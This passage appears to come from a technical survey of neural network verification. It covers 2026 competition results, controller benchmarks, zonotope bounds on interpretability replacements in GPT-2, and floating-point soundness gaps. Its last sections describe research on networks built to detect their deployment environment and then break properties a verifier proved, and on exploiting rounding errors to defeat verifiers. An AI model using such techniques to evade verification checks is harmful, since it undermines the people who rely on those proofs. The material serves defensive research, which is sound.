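
| Tool | Place | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
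| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, PyRAT 79%, NNV 59%, CORA 53% and nnenum 41%. PyRAT also came third in the extended track. Some benchmarks there ask about two runs of a network at once, and PyRAT's developers credit its relational zonotopes for handling them.

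Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, combines zonotopes, star sets, tuned CROWN bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner.

### What the scores can show

These rankings compare whole programs, so they don't show whether zonotopes are better or worse than CROWN's bounds. For example, SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, but it proved 544 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, without splitting. CORA's zonotopes usually give looser bounds than α-CROWN, but CORA proved 878 properties because it splits and refines. SuperSimple also ran on different hardware, without a GPU.

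Engineering affects how many properties a verifier proves, even when the method stays the same. The group behind NNV also entered n2v, a Python successor that uses star sets, zonotopes and boxes. n2v proved 632 properties, while NNV proved 1,028.

The score also depends heavily on how many kinds of network a tool supports. CORA's results cover 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and PyRAT's cover all 24. CORA averaged 81 points per benchmark covered, and PyRAT averaged 76. This suggests that CORA lost more points through missing benchmarks than through poor results on the ones it handled. It doesn't show that CORA is the stronger tool, because the benchmarks it left out may have been the hardest for it.

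A low number of incorrect answers also does not establish that a tool is sound. The organisers have no independent check for most claimed proofs and detect a false one mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples the input region and reports a property as true if its estimated output range looks safe. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet it received credit for 204 properties and had only two results marked incorrect. NNV also has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and answers from this mode are scored like proofs.

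Ladner and colleagues hope tools will eventually produce proofs that others can check. For now, two benchmarks help expose errors. One, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as neural networks, so the organisers know which properties are true.

Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, leaves some realistic problems undecided. On six image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. On one of these networks, it timed out on 14% of the properties. The benchmark's proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, argues that verification time has become a major obstacle to progress in robust training.

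### Networks as controllers

VNN-COMP tests mostly single networks, whereas ARCH-COMP's neural network category tests networks that control a machine. The verifier must enclose the network's possible decisions, then the machine's possible motion until the next decision, and repeat both steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools approached 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, for the motion. CROWN-Reach and immrax use CROWN's bounds for the network.

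The networks are small, but the verifier has to apply them many times:

| Task | Controller | Decisions | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 in 5 s | A car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden ReLU layers | 20 in 20 s | All four state variables stay between −2 and 2 |
| Simple car model | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 50 in 10 s | The car reaches a target region |

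Each state variable of the cart starts in an interval of width 0.1, and the car model's speed starts between 1.5 and 1.51. These narrow starting regions keep the first ReLU errors small, which matters because repeated propagation can multiply those errors at every step, as Fingerhut and colleagues found with their water tanks.

CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA recomputes that run with sets, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors and so can't prove the violation. If none does, CORA tries to prove the property for the whole starting region.

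Sasaki and colleagues deliberately don't rank the tools. Comparisons need caution partly because the tools don't always analyse the same system. In the original benchmarks, the controller holds each decision until the next one, but immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously.

### Language models

Language models are the largest networks to which researchers have recently applied zonotopes, though only to parts of each model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff (2026), applies CORA to tools for interpreting these models. One, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, each with a human-readable label. Another, the transcoder, imitates one of the model's feedforward networks. An interpretation based on either tool is reliable only if the replacement closely matches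 the original.

The main experiments use GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The input region at each layer is a box around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. CORA then bounds how much the model's computation and its replacement can differ in any coordinate, over all points in this box. The two computations share input symbols, so much of their common dependence on the input cancels.

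The autoencoder has 24,576 features, compared with 768 activations per word in GPT-2. Adding an error symbol for every feature would require a matrix of 623 million entries. Ladner and Althoff avoid this matrix because the features form a single layer between two affine maps. They compute the range of each feature with interval arithmetic, which is exact here because the input region is a box. These ranges let them fix all the slopes in advance and multiply the two affine maps into one 768-by-768 matrix. They enclose the errors in a box. This reduces time and memory by a factor of about 32. Checking one layer for one sentence typically took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

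For the first layer, CORA proved that the autoencoder's error stays below 1 in every coordinate for a typical sentence. This bound doesn't guarantee much accuracy, because paraphrasing a sentence can change GPT-2's activations by about as much. Both the proven bounds and the errors that attacks found grew in later layers, so the growth in the bounds doesn't come only from loose zonotopes.

Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with set-based training lowered the proven bound by about 90%. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

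These proofs don't cover the computation from the input words to the layer. The boxes come from sampled activations, because propagating a zonotope through all the earlier layers would make it too large. Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each layer separately, then connect the proofs by showing that its output set fits inside the next layer's box. At layer 6, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. They also report bounds, again one layer at a time, for replacements in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters.

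*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2, from a small region around the input embeddings to the choice among 50,257 possible next tokens. It builds zonotopes from the model's Jacobian, the matrix of its local derivatives. The derivatives change within the region, so the method widens its bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 2.0, attacks found no wrong certificates among 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and the method certified 40% of cases at a radius of 0.002. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but smaller factors had produced wrong certificates. The factor was chosen by testing, so these certificates are not proofs like DeepZ's, which rest on a bound for every error.

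### Rounding inside the verifier

If a verifier ignores the rounding in its calculations, it may compute a lower bound slightly above zero when the correct bound is below zero, and so report that it has proved a property when it hasn't.

In single precision, one rounding changes a number by up to about 6 parts in 100 million. In the worst case, the rounding errors in a sum of 10,000 products can add up to about 0.06% of the sum of the products' absolute values. This rarely matters if the correct class wins by a wide margin. But branch and bound stops splitting a region as soon as its lower bound is positive, so a proof with thousands of regions can easily include some with tiny margins, and an error in any one of them invalidates the proof.

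DeepZ prevents this by using interval coefficients and rounding their ends outward, so the exact value always lies inside the interval. However, shared terms may no longer cancel completely, because subtracting two intervals leaves a small remainder.

PyRAT has a similar protection against rounding errors, but it doesn't work on a GPU. Lemesle and colleagues also let users switch it off to save time. PyRAT's 2025 competition entry ran on a machine without a GPU, but the 2026 entry used one for large networks. A proof computed on a GPU guarantees that the network is safe only if the rounding errors are smaller than the margin, and the proof doesn't establish that they are.

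Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that ignoring rounding has practical consequences. A complete verifier that ignores rounding is exact only in theory, and their search finds misclassified inputs inside regions that such a verifier had declared robust. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to return wrong results.

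For their proofs about GPT-2's replacements, Ladner and Althoff checked the mathematics of their added steps with the proof assistant Lean. This rules out mistakes in those derivations, but not rounding errors in the MATLAB program that computes the bounds.

### Rounding inside the deployed network

Even a verifier that accounts perfectly for its own rounding errors usually proves a statement about the network as a function on real numbers. But the deployed network also rounds, and its results can depend on the order in which it adds numbers.

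Suppose a network computes y = 10⁸ + x − 10⁸, with x between 1 and 2. In real arithmetic, y equals x, so a sound verifier can prove that y is at least 1. But single-precision numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. A computer that works from left to right therefore rounds 10⁸ + x to 10⁸ and outputs 0, which violates the bound even though the proof is correct. A computer that subtracts the two large numbers first outputs x, which satisfies the bound.

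Rounding outward during verification doesn't reliably help. Interval arithmetic in the same left-to-right order gives [0, 8], which includes the faulty output. In the other order it gives [1, 2], which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that the first computer produces. Verification would therefore require knowing the order used in deployment, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

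In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász and colleagues (2025) exploited this gap. They built networks that detect features of the deployment environment, such as the precision or order of the operations, and then violate the property the verifier had proved. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were designed to be malicious, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks violate a certified property by accident. It matters most when someone verifies a network from an untrusted party. Szász and colleagues also argue that verifying the deployed program takes much more computation than verifying the real-valued function.

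VNN-COMP faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received points for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network in a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output misses the unsafe region by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but its answer doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, so the verdict on borderline inputs still depends on the software that runs the network.
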